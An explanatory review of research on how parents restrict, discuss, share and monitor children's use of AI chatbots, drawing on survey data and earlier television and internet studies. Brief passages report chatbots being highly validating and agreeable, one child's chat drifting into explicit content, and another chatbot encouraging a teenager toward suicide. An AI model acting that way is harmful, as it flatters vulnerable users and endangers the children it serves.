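# Restrictive and active parental mediation of children's use of AI assistants

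## What parental mediation means, and how children use AI assistants

Parental mediation is what parents do to manage, discuss, share or watch their children's use of media. Researchers developed the idea for television, extended it to the internet in the 2000s, and have begun applying it to AI assistants since 2023. AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, that answer questions on almost any subject. A related product, the AI companion, is a chatbot that people build or use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The two overlap, since a teenager can confide in ChatGPT as easily as in an invented character on Character.AI.

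### Four strategies

Four kinds of mediation cover most of what parents do.

| Strategy | What the parent does | With television | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive mediation | Sets rules or technical limits on whether, when, how long or for what the child uses a medium | No programmes after eight o'clock | Fifteen minutes of ChatGPT a day |
| Active mediation | Talks with the child about what a medium says, how it works and how far to trust it | Explaining that an advertisement is there to sell the toy | Asking how the child could check a date the chatbot gave for a history essay |
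| Co-use | Uses the medium together with the child | Watching a cartoon side by side (co-viewing) | Typing in a question about volcanoes together and reading the answer |
| Monitoring | Learns what the child did from logs, summaries or alerts, without taking part | Looking through the viewing history of a streaming account | Reading the saved chats |

The first three strategies come from television research. In 1999 Patti Valkenburg and colleagues asked parents of children aged 5 to 12 about 30 things a parent might do about television. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to occur together. Symons, Ponnet and colleagues (2017), in *A Factorial Validation of Parental Mediation Strategies with Regard to Internet Use*, describe the three resulting groups: talking about television, setting rules about it, and watching it together, whether or not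 anybody spoke. Also in 1999, Amy Nathanson used the same three strategies in research on children's aggression to see how each related to a child's behaviour.

In 2008, Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper repeated the exercise for the internet, with 24 practices and families of 9- to 17-year-olds, and found different groups. Talking and sharing merged into one strategy, which they called active co-use. They reasoned that two people can watch a programme in silence but can hardly use a website together without discussing it. Restriction split into two groups, rules about contact (such as no instant messaging) and filtering software. Monitoring was a new group, because a computer keeps a record that a parent can read afterwards.

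Some of the practices in that scheme fitted more than one group, as Symons and colleagues point out, and later teams grouped them differently. A study of children aged 2 to 12 found talk and co-use to be separate again. Symons and colleagues questioned the mother, the father and a teenager in each of 357 families and identified six strategies. *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* (2026) also lists six, including supervision, which means staying nearby while the child is online. The number seems to depend a good deal on the children's ages and the questions researchers asked, so the four in the table are best taken as a working vocabulary.

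Research on parental mediation of generative AI has only started. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 families about ChatGPT and adapted the older model to their findings. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, used the resulting categories to sort 139 posts about children and AI companions from parenting forums on Reddit. Parents described restriction in 39% of the posts, supervision (mostly reading chat logs) in 37%, talk about rules or risks in 32%, and co-use in 3% (four posts). Parents tend to post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so these shares probably overstate blocking and log-reading in ordinary homes. A 2026 review, *Family-school autonomy support for children’s responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, calls the family evidence on AI thin and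 largely descriptive, which seems right.

### What an assistant changes

An AI assistant's answer doesn't exist until the child asks for it, so nobody can give it an age rating in advance, as they can a film. Nor can a parent look it up beforehand, as a parent in 1999 could look up a programme in the listings. A filter can block a website by its address, but a blocklist can only block an assistant entirely. A conversation can also become unsuitable partway through. One parent in the Reddit posts found that a child's chat history had begun harmlessly and drifted into explicit content. A useful filter would have to judge the meaning of each reply as it appeared, and Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) report in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* that parents want this kind of filtering.

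Talking to an AI assistant is also more private than watching television was. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by a US nonprofit that rates media for families, found that 78% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI do so on their own device, and only 26% on a shared family device. Among users aged 9 to 12, 64% used their own device. School computers and tablets were the second most common, at 44%, and settings on a family's devices often don't apply to them.

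An AI assistant's reply depends on what the child has typed so far, and sometimes on what the assistant has stored from earlier chats. A parent who tries the product therefore learns how it behaves in general, but little about the replies their own child has received. The psychologist Cindy Liu, interviewed for Mass General Brigham's *Five Things to Know* (2026), still recommends trying it. The same article describes chatbots as often highly validating and agreeable, which puts a parent who has to say no at a disadvantage. Several parents on Reddit worried that their children would take problems to a chatbot instead of to them.

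An assistant can also do some of the talking that active mediation used to leave to the parent. Unlike a television, which could not tell a child what a scene meant, an assistant can explain its own answers at any length, though its explanation of a wrong answer may sound as good as that of a right one. In the interviews for *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care*, parents of young children described AI as a conversational partner, an entertainer and a learning companion that their children address directly.

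The main difficulty in setting rules is probably that one product serves all these purposes. Families used to be able to allow the encyclopedia and forbid the chat room. A parent who allows ChatGPT for help with fractions also allows it for advice about a falling-out with a friend at midnight, unless they add a rule about purposes. Mass General Brigham mentions emerging research in which people who frequently use AI for everyday tasks turn to it more often than others when they are lonely or want help with their mental health. This is a correlation, and it may only mean that people who like the tool use it for everything.

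### What children use assistants for

The fullest recent figures by age come from the Common Sense Media survey, which questioned 1,204 US children in March 2026.

| Share of US children, March 2026 | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among all children** | | | |
| Use any kind of AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Use AI every day | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
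| Would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| **Among those who use AI, have ever used it for** | | | |
| Fun or entertainment | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Making images, stories, music and so on | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice on health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on their future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% |
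| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Children's use of AI assistants for play and for making things hardly varies with age. Their use for schoolwork rises until about 13 and then levels off near the maximum. Personal use keeps rising, so children's questions become more private at the ages when parents usually relax their rules.

The top row includes the AI summaries above search results, which Common Sense Media counted as AI. Because 75% of the children had seen these summaries, the chatbot row is the better guide to their use of assistants. The lower rows count anyone who has ever done the listed activity. Of the young AI users, 37% had discussed feelings or problems with AI, but only 13% did so at least weekly. When asked where they would go first with such a problem, 5% of all the children chose a chatbot and 56% chose a trusted adult.

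Other surveys put emotional use lower or higher, depending mostly on the question. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, along with their parents, in September and October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 12% of the teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) covers a study of mental health advice with an older sample. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of US teenagers had used a chatbot as a companion. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend might reasonably answer differently depending on whether the question was about "support", "advice", a "companion" or "discussing your feelings".

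*A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a summary of Pew data by the California School Boards Association (CSBA), reports that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. About 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some of it and 23% did a little.

### What parents know, allow and talk about

Pew also asked the parents, and published their answers separately as *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026). While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, 51% of parents said their teenager did, 18% said their teenager did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. This means that in at least 13% of families, or at least a fifth of those with a teenager who uses chatbots, the parent didn't report the use. The share would be higher if some parents wrongly said yes.

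In a Pew survey, about eight in ten parents said they would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, and roughly six in ten with using one for help on schoolwork. Fewer than a third accepted casual conversation, and 18% accepted emotional support or advice, the only use that a majority rejected. Three in ten lower-income parents accepted emotional support or advice. Pew didn't ask why they were more open to it, but the cost of human help may be part of the reason.

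Just over half of the parents said they ever talk with their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten had never done so. Liu, Wang and Yip (2026) found a much lower figure in their preprint, *Parent-Child AI Discussions Are Uncommon*. According to Berkane and colleagues' account of the preprint, only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

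The two results are compatible. Pew's question had no time limit and covered any talk about using chatbots, so one chat two years ago would count, as would a remark about a funny picture. Liu, Wang and Yip asked about a recent conversation on a particular subject. The time limit probably matters more than the subject. When Common Sense Media asked children whether a parent had ever talked with them about using AI safely, 56% said yes. That is close to Pew's figure, so narrowing the subject does not seem to lower the figure much. Age makes little difference, with 53% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 57% of teenagers recalling such a talk. The comparison is rough, since children answered this survey and parents answered the other two. Still, the most likely explanation is that many families have had the conversation once but few repeat it.

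### The goal: discernment

Whether mediation works depends on its aim. One aim is to keep children away from harmful material, and a filter or a ban can help with that. Another is to help children judge an assistant's answers, but this aim is easy to define badly.

Discernment means accepting right answers and doubting wrong ones. Overtrust means accepting an assistant's answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. Suppose an assistant gives three children the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong. Ana accepts all ten. Ben, who has heard that chatbots make things up, accepts none. Cleo accepts seven of the right answers and one of the wrong ones.

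If a teacher counts correct verdicts, Ana and Cleo tie at eight out of ten and Ben gets two. But Ana's score only reflects the assistant's accuracy, and it would fall with a worse assistant. A better test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers a child accepts from the percentage of right answers the child accepts. Ana accepts every answer, so she gets 100% minus 100%, which is zero. Ben also gets zero, since he accepts none. Cleo gets 87.5% minus 50%, or 37.5 points, and is the only one of the three telling right answers from wrong ones. A parent who only warns that AI can't be trusted may turn a child like Ana into one like Ben, who rejects right answers along with wrong ones.

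There are signs that children like Ana are common. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, 35% disagreed and 23% didn't know. Children who said they knew a lot about how AI works were only slightly more likely to disagree (37%). This is weak evidence of overtrust, though. Current assistants answer most schoolbook questions correctly, so children who agreed may only have been reporting that experience. The question also measures a general belief, and a child who holds that mistaken belief could still notice a wrong date.

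The child has to know something about the period to notice the wrong date, which is one reason why independent judgment includes being able to do the work without the assistant. The other reason is that a child can lose practice without anyone noticing, because the homework is still correct. *Using AI to Augment, Not Replace Our Learning*, an article by a student, Willow Y., for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, summarises a 2025 experiment in which Bastani and colleagues tested this with around 1,000 high school students solving mathematics problems. One group had an ordinary chatbot, a second had a version instructed to support learning, and a third had no AI.

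While the tools were available, the ordinary chatbot group did 48% better than the students without AI, and the tutor group did 127% better. After the researchers took the tools away, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than the students who had never had them, and the tutor group did about the same as those students. Neither group's marks with the assistant were a guide to what the students could do alone.

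Among children who use AI for homework, 16% told Common Sense Media that they find it hard to start or finish when they can't use it, as did 28% of those who use it for homework daily. In UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age*, the researcher Ying Xu worries most that children who get used to turning to AI for answers may find it difficult to stop even when they want to. Most young users (77%) say they usually try to solve a question themselves before asking AI, compared with 65% of daily users. Heavy use may make children less likely to try first. But children who struggle to stay focused on assignments also use AI for schoolwork more often (56% at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children), so part of that difference probably existed before they started using AI.

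## What television and internet studies found when strategies were compared

Researchers compared these strategies for television and the internet for about twenty years before parents had to make decisions about chatbots. Almost all of the comparisons are surveys in which researchers ask families what the parents do, measure something about the child, and calculate the correlation between the two. The correlations were weak, and their causes are often unclear.

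### Television: very small correlations

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) averaged the results of 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one each for restriction, active mediation and co-viewing. The outcomes were aggression, substance use, sexual behaviour and the time children spent with media.

The results are correlations, written r, which range from −1 to +1. An r of 0 means that knowing how much a parent uses a strategy doesn't help predict the outcome. A negative r means that more of one goes with less of the other. Squaring r gives the share of the differences between children in that outcome (the variance) that the parent's strategy statistically accounts for.

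| Strategy | Outcome | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | All four together | −.06 | 0.36% |
| Co-viewing | All four together | +.09 | 0.81% |
| Active mediation | All four together | Not significant | – |
| Active mediation | Aggression | −.08 | 0.64% |
| Active mediation | Sexual behaviour | −.06 | 0.36% |
| Active mediation | Substance use | −.11 | 1.21% |

Suppose 1,000 teenagers live with strict media rules and 1,000 with lax ones, and we divide all 2,000 into a more aggressive half and a less aggressive half. If the correlation (r) were −.06, about 470 of the teenagers with strict rules would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 530 of those with lax rules. At −.11, the numbers would be 445 and 555. No parent could notice a difference that small in their own child, but it might still matter to a health ministry if the rules caused it.

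Active mediation was associated with less of three kinds of behaviour, but its overall association was not statistically significant, meaning it could have been due to chance. This is probably because of the fourth outcome, media time. Lukavská, Vacek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Parental Behavior towards Children’s Use of Media and Screen-Devices* that Collier and colleagues found almost no relation between any strategy and media time, except that co-viewing was associated with slightly more of it. Talking about a violent film may change how a child interprets it without reducing the time the child spends watching.

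I hesitate to read the positive association for co-viewing as evidence against watching together, because families that watch together every evening necessarily watch a lot.

The meta-analysis also contains little evidence on newer media. According to Lukavská and colleagues, it included only eight studies of restriction and two of active mediation that looked at time spent online or gaming, and neither strategy showed an effect.

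### The internet: less risk, and less of everything else

Livingstone and Helsper (2008), in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, used a British survey from early 2004 to see which parental practices were associated with fewer online risks. Children aged 12 to 17 reported whether they had experienced any of 15 risks. For example, 41% had landed on a pornographic site by accident, 46% had given out personal information, and 9% had met someone in person after first knowing them online.

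The analysis was a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to risk while holding the other measured factors constant. The child's age, sex, frequency of use and online skills explained 28% of the differences in risk. Adding the parents' mediation as a single score explained almost nothing more. When Livingstone and Helsper separated the four strategies, they found that children whose parents banned things like email, chat rooms and instant messaging met with somewhat fewer risks overall (a standardised coefficient of −.12, where 0 again means no relation). Active co-use, filters and monitoring were not significantly related to risk.

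Part of that link must be mechanical, because a child without email can't receive pornographic junk mail, which 28% of these children had received. But banning email doesn't teach a child what to do with junk mail later. Livingstone and Helsper suggest that active co-use may have failed because many parents knew much less about the internet than about television. Parents who are new to chatbots may be in the same position.

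EU Kids Online's *How can parents support children's internet safety?* reports more favorable results for talking with children, based on a larger survey of 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. Active mediation was associated with lower risk, less harm, and more online activities and skills. Restriction was also associated with lower risk, but with fewer opportunities and skills.

Livingstone, Ólafsson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries for *Maximizing opportunities and minimizing risks for children online*. The parents' answers formed two groups, restriction and what the team named enabling mediation. Enabling mediation combined talk about use and safety with monitoring, technical controls and help the child had asked for. Parents also reported how often their child did 17 online activities (the opportunities) and which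 of ten risks the child had encountered in the past year.

Enabling mediation went with more opportunities and more risks, and restriction with fewer of both. The team looked for a combination that would raise opportunities and lower risks, and found none. Their model gave these predictions, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely children differ) above the average:

| Enabling mediation | Restriction | Opportunities | Risks |
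|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.62 | +0.42 |
| High | Medium | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Low | Low | +0.13 | +0.04 |

In the table's bottom row, children whose parents did little mediation of any kind had as many opportunities as children in the middle row, and fewer risks. This odd result is a good reason not to read the table as cause and effect, since that would imply that many parents should stop mediating.

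Talking was therefore associated with no difference in risk in 2008, less risk in the EU Kids Online survey, and more risk in 2017. The 2017 result may be partly because the team counted reading a child's browsing history, as well as talking, as enabling mediation. It may be more because parents answered the questions. They could report only the risks they knew about, and a parent who talks with a child and checks the browser will know about more of them. Kuldas, Sargioti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?*, cite an Irish survey in which 40 children had met someone in person after getting to know them online, and 37 of their parents didn't know.

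Risk is also not the same as harm. Livingstone and colleagues argue that skilled children may face more risks and cope with them, and that coping builds resilience. Their survey couldn't test this because it didn't measure harm.

### Whether the rule or the trouble came first

Many later studies dealt with problematic use, which a child has trouble controlling and which disrupts daily life. In 2023 Fam and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 41 such studies. Restriction had no significant correlation with problematic use. Active mediation and co-use did, but the results were more complicated when the team divided the studies into subgroups.

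An average effect near zero can hide opposite results in individual studies. Nielsen and colleagues' review, *Linking parental mediation practices to adolescents' problematic online screen use* (2019), found no type of mediation that was consistently associated with more or less problematic use. Lukavská and colleagues tallied 12 studies on restriction and problematic internet use. Six found less problematic use where parents restricted more, three found no relation, and three found more problematic use. For gaming, three studies found each result. Active mediation did slightly better for internet use, with six favourable results, four null and one unfavourable.

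Some of this disagreement comes from treating two different things as restriction. *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a systematic review, separates rules that parents set in advance from reactive restrictions, such as telling a child to put the phone away right now. Rules were associated with less problematic use and reactive restrictions with more. These associations don't by themselves show that clear rules protect children or that sudden interventions harm them.

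Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media*. They surveyed 1,928 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 on average, and again one and two years later. Each time, the adolescents reported symptoms of problematic social media use, their parents' rules, and how often their parents stepped in to stop them. The team then examined whether changes in the parents' behaviour came before or after changes in symptoms.

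When an adolescent reported more symptoms than usual, the parents had fewer rules a year later (coefficients of about −.25) and used reactive restrictions more often (about +.26). Neither rules nor reactive restrictions predicted later symptoms. The whole pattern in the systematic review could therefore arise without any effect of parents on children. A parent whose rules keep failing may give up on them and take the phone away instead. A survey taken on a single day will then show few rules, many confrontations and a child in difficulty.

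This is the best evidence on the question, but it has limits. Only 712 of the adolescents took part in the third year. A yearly survey would miss an effect that appears and fades within a month. Most Dutch children get a phone at around nine, and Geurts and colleagues acknowledge that rules set at that point might still have helped. They also suggest that a rule's effect could depend on how parents present it.

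Other findings also suggest that parents may set rules in response to risks their children have already met. In Livingstone and Helsper's survey, children whose parents reported a ban on giving out personal information were more likely to have given it out (r = +.11). Livingstone and Helsper suspected that some parents had made the rule after finding out. *Parental mediation of children's online risks* (Helsper et al., 2024) studied what leads parents to mediate, and a later summary of the work lists the parents' sense of danger and earlier experience of online risks among the predictors. According to Kuldas and colleagues, it is still unclear whether parents set rules to learn about risks or because they have already learned about them.

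### Parents who do one thing tend to do the others

Even if researchers knew the order of events, they would have difficulty attributing a result to one strategy. In Livingstone and Helsper's data, the correlations between the four strategies ranged from .30 to .63. Wang (2026), in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, found a correlation of .40 between restriction and enabling mediation, and correlations of just over .50 between each of these and monitoring. These correlations are several times larger than any that Collier and colleagues found between a strategy and an outcome. If strict parents also talk with their children more, a researcher who measures only rules may mistake the effects of talking for effects of the rules.

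Researchers can separate the strategies by entering them all into one model, as *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction* does with five. Active mediation was associated with less internet addiction (−.21) and monitoring with more (+.19), while restriction, co-use and technical limits showed no significant association. The model accounts for overlap between the strategies but doesn't establish whether the monitoring or the addiction came first, since parents have good reason to start checking on a child who can't stop using the internet.

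Wang instead sorted families by their mix of strategies, using yearly surveys of 9,881 adolescents in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal from 2021 to 2023. The families fell into three groups that differed mainly in how much mediation the parents did. At the first survey, 40% of the adolescents reported little mediation of either kind, 35% a moderate amount and 24% a lot. No group had parents who were strict but rarely talked with their children, though Wang notes that a questionnaire covering more kinds of mediation might have found one.

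Adolescents who reported little mediation were less satisfied with life and felt less supported by their families than those who reported a moderate amount or a lot. The high-mediation group did no better than the moderate group on either measure, but had fewer negative feelings and more confidence in their own abilities. Wang concludes that some involvement is better than none.

The evidence for that is thin, though it may still be true. A child's group accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the differences in wellbeing. The surveys ran for three years, but the wellbeing comparison used only first-year answers, so it can't show whether the mediation or the wellbeing came first. Adolescents who get on well with their parents may also be more likely to remember helpful conversations. In the same data, feeling supported by the family correlated .24 with enabling mediation and only .05 with restriction,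 which suggests that warmth at home accounts for part of the result.

Over the three years, as the children grew older, the share reporting little mediation rose from about 36% to 54%, with increases in all six countries. About 93% of adolescents in that group were still in it a year later, so by their children's account, parents who stopped mediating rarely started again.

In *Associations between prior parental mediation and digital wellbeing among young adults*, Ren, Ma and Wang (2026) studied children after they had left home, asking 994 first-year students in Xi'an, China, what mediation their parents had used and how satisfying their digital lives were now. Only active mediation was associated with greater digital wellbeing. The students' own rules for putting devices away partly explained this association, which would be consistent with children adopting limits they have discussed.

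Ren and colleagues also found a group whose parents had mainly restricted their use, but it made up just 4% of the sample, or about 41 students. Students whose parents were highly involved or mainly supportive reported the best digital wellbeing. If supportive parents did as well without many rules, that would count in favour of talking. But these findings depend on students' memories, and a contented student may remember a nagging parent as supportive.

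### Parents and children describe different homes

Livingstone and Helsper could compare parents' and children's accounts of the same ban. The table shows how strongly each account correlated with whether the child did what was banned.

| Activity | Ban reported by the parent | Ban reported by the child |
|---|---|---|
| Using chat rooms | −.23 | −.31 |
| Using instant messaging | −.25 | −.28 |
| Buying things | −.01 | −.32 |
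| Giving out personal information | +.11 | −.18 |

For chat and messaging, the results were much the same whether parents or children reported the rule. For buying things, children's behavior was clearly related to bans the children reported, but unrelated to bans their parents reported. Some parents may have thought they had made a rule when the child heard only a remark. Others may have wanted to look responsible to researchers. Children who obey a rule may also be more likely to remember it.

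*Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children’s Positive Digital Well-being*, a conference paper drawing on 639 results from 88 studies, found that the strength of these links varied with the source of the answers, the child's sex and the region. Surprisingly, it didn't vary with the child's age.

Researchers also disagree on what to ask. Kuldas and colleagues describe an earlier review of ten scales for measuring parental mediation, which found no consistent support for two categories, three, or any other set. British research had treated monitoring and technical controls as enabling, while American research had treated them as restrictive. A parent who installs a filter and reads the browser history would therefore count as enabling in one study and restrictive in another.

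Findings differ on whether restriction and enabling mediation go together, perhaps because the studies measured restriction differently. Wang found that they did, but in the 2017 survey by Livingstone and colleagues they were almost unrelated. Wang asked adolescents whether their parents set rules, while Livingstone and colleagues asked parents which activities the child could do freely, only with permission, or never. These measures can give different results because a parent can set many rules and still forbid very little.

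Lukavská and colleagues add that many scales mix good and bad versions of the same strategy, such as agreeing a time limit and ordering a child off a device without warning. When they tried to measure the harmful versions separately, in a survey of 341 Czech and Slovak parents, answers to questions meant to measure the same thing were only weakly related. Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure these strategies, and averaging the results of 50 or 80 studies can't fix that.

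### What the studies measured

Even with these cautions, which strategy works better depends a good deal on the outcome measured. Chen and Shi combined 52 studies with about 74,000 participants in a 2019 meta-analysis. By Wang's account, restriction did more than active mediation to reduce screen time, while active mediation and co-use did more to reduce risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content.

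*How parental mediation relates to digital device use in primary and secondary school students* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among 1,235 parent-child pairs in Chengdu, China. Restriction was associated with less time on devices and less entertainment use, while active mediation and co-use were associated with better parent-child interaction. Parents reported their strategies and children reported the rest, which is a better design than having one person report everything. But the measure of device use included quarrels over devices, and the measure of interaction also included quarrels, so this overlap probably explains some of the link found between the two.

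In a 2025 meta-analysis of 88 studies, apparently the source of the conference paper's data, Tan and colleagues found that active, supportive mediation had the strongest link with good outcomes such as digital skills, literacy and resilience. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, restriction and monitoring were also linked with these outcomes, but more weakly, which conflicts with the idea that limits always reduce a child's opportunities. Co-use had the strongest link with avoiding bad outcomes, although in Collier and colleagues' older, television-heavy data it was linked with slightly worse outcomes.

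Researchers have measured time spent, risk, harm, aggression, drinking and drug use, sexual behaviour, symptoms of problematic use, and wellbeing, but they have seldom measured children's judgment. None of the surveys by Livingstone, Geurts, Wang, Zhao, Ren and their colleagues gave children true and false statements and recorded which ones they believed.

Digital literacy comes closest to discernment, but it is often rated rather than tested. In the 2017 survey, parents rated how well their child could find and handle information online, and the team used the ratings to explain the parents' choices rather than to measure the effects of those choices. Livingstone and Helsper also cite television research in which active mediation left children more sceptical of what they saw. But scepticism is only half of discernment, which also requires accepting correct information. Ben would have scored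 very well on scepticism because he rejected all ten of the assistant's answers.

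## Finding out what a child does with an assistant

A parent can find out what a child does with an assistant by asking the child, by reading the saved chats or a summary of them, or by waiting for the company to send an alert. Some parents aren't sure whether their child uses an assistant at all.

| Way of finding out | What the parent learns | What the parent misses | Likely cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
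| Asking the child | What the child uses the assistant for and thinks of its answers | Whatever the child keeps back | Low, unless the questions feel like an interrogation |
| Reading the chats | The exact words on one account | Deleted chats, other accounts, what the child believed | High, above all if the parent reads in secret |
| Reading a summary | The main topics and how often they come up | Tone, detail and context | Somewhere in between |
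| Receiving an alert | That there may be a serious danger | Everything less serious, and some emergencies | Low until a false alarm |

### What shows from outside the conversation

Berkane and colleagues compared what parents and teenagers write on Reddit about AI companions, including assistants that teenagers use for company or support. They collected 139 posts from six parenting forums and 1,489 from two forums for teenagers, all from January 2023 to July 2026.

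| Share of posts that mention | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Use for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or other unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Some uses leave signs outside the chat, such as a light under the bedroom door at two in the morning, which would explain why parents mention dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Other uses, such as sexual messages, stand out once a parent opens the chat. A conversation about a fight with a friend leaves no sign outside the chat and looks like any other conversation within it.

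The parents' strategies fit this account. Parents who supervised mostly looked for such traces, and they typically restricted use after finding something. Only co-use, which parents hardly ever described, brings a parent into the conversation. Berkane and colleagues doubt that it would reveal much emotional use, since few teenagers would confide in a chatbot while a parent watched. They conclude that parents will learn about this use only if the child tells them.

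I find the explanation plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The teenagers' and parents' posts came from different forums, so we can't tell what these teenagers' parents had noticed. A parent who knows that their daughter asks ChatGPT about her friends may see no reason to post about it. Parents' posts also covered children of any age, including preschoolers, and the 5% for emotional support is seven posts. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed only moderately with human coders about which posts described emotional support as a benefit. The gap between 27% and 5% is wide enough to remain even with a good deal of error, but it describes what people post on Reddit, and other families may differ.

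### What children choose to tell

Researchers had a similar argument about teenagers' lives offline. For decades, studies had found that teenagers whose parents monitored them got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, questioned whether this meant that parents should keep a closer watch. Nearly all of those studies had measured monitoring by asking how much the parents knew, and a parent can know a lot without checking anything if the child comes home and talks.

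Stattin and Kerr separately measured the possible sources of parents' knowledge among Swedish adolescents. What the teenagers volunteered predicted that knowledge more strongly than the parents' own efforts to find out.

Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that finding but dispute an assumption that spread after it, that monitoring can help a child only by informing the parent. A teenager who knows a parent could check their phone's location may avoid certain places even if the parent never checks. Aks and colleagues found three studies that tested the assumption. Where they could calculate a share, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of the link between monitoring and how the child was doing.

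They take the remaining link as a sign that monitoring also works in other ways, which may be too generous. In the largest of the three studies, with 3,998 US high school students, those whose parents monitored more reported more substance use than students whose parents knew just as much but monitored less. Perhaps the parents who monitored more already had a reason to.

A child who knows that a parent can read the chats may change what they type, even if the parent never looks. That could discourage the child from asking for something dangerous, but it could equally discourage questions about their own body or trouble at home.

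Later studies followed families over time. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that when teenagers told their parents more, their delinquency later fell, and when their delinquency fell, they later told their parents more. Keijsers had earlier found neither link within families. If the links are real, openness is partly a sign that a child has little to hide, so a parent can't assume that more talk caused the better behaviour.

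It's also unclear how much parents can increase openness by asking questions. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. Neither parents' questions nor rules about reporting one's whereabouts predicted how open the adolescents were later. Questions did predict more openness when the researchers left out the survey items about keeping secrets and counted only what adolescents volunteered. Adolescents who reported that their parents used guilt or withheld affection tended to feel overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled later told their parents less.

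Selçuk and colleagues also cite research in which adolescents disclosed more when they didn't find questions intrusive. So "Did it tell you anything odd this week?" is probably a better question than "What have you been using it for?", though none of these studies compared the two. According to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, questioning can make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who get on badly with their parents. Parents in that research also often overestimated how much they knew.

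### Reading the chats

Parents can find things in a chat log that a child would never bring up. One parent in the Reddit posts found encouragement toward suicide in their daughter's chat history, and it would be hard to argue that they should have respected her privacy instead of reading it.

Reading logs regularly, though, works less well than it sounds. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* drew on 253 Character.AI conversations provided by eleven young people, and some took up to 40 minutes to read. A parent with a job will skim, and is more likely to notice explicit messages than a child's worries. Children can also use a second account or delete chats, as another parent on Reddit knew their daughter was doing.

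For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers. Some parents checked chat histories or shared an account with their child. But parents generally assumed that children used AI for schoolwork or experiments, while teenagers described confiding in chatbots and adding them to group chats with friends.

A parent also can't learn much about a child's judgment from a chat log. If ChatGPT gives a wrong date and the chat ends there, the log doesn't show whether the child copied the date into an essay or looked it up and found the mistake, so the parent has to ask.

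A summary of topics would take less time to read than a full transcript and expose less of what the child wrote. If it listed friendships alongside schoolwork, it might also reveal emotional use that a parent skimming the transcript would miss. But a summary that covers only flagged messages would leave out ordinary conversations.

Children's opinions of monitoring software are mostly bad. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports that when Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed children's reviews of parental control apps, 76% gave a single star, and children described harm to their relationship with their parents. The true share of unhappy children is surely lower, because contented children have little reason to write a review. Many of these apps restricted phone use as well as monitoring it, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about privacy.

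Better evidence on privacy comes from *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), a three-year study of 497 Dutch adolescents and both their parents. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' increased secrecy partly explained this. If the link is causal, parents who snoop end up knowing less than before.

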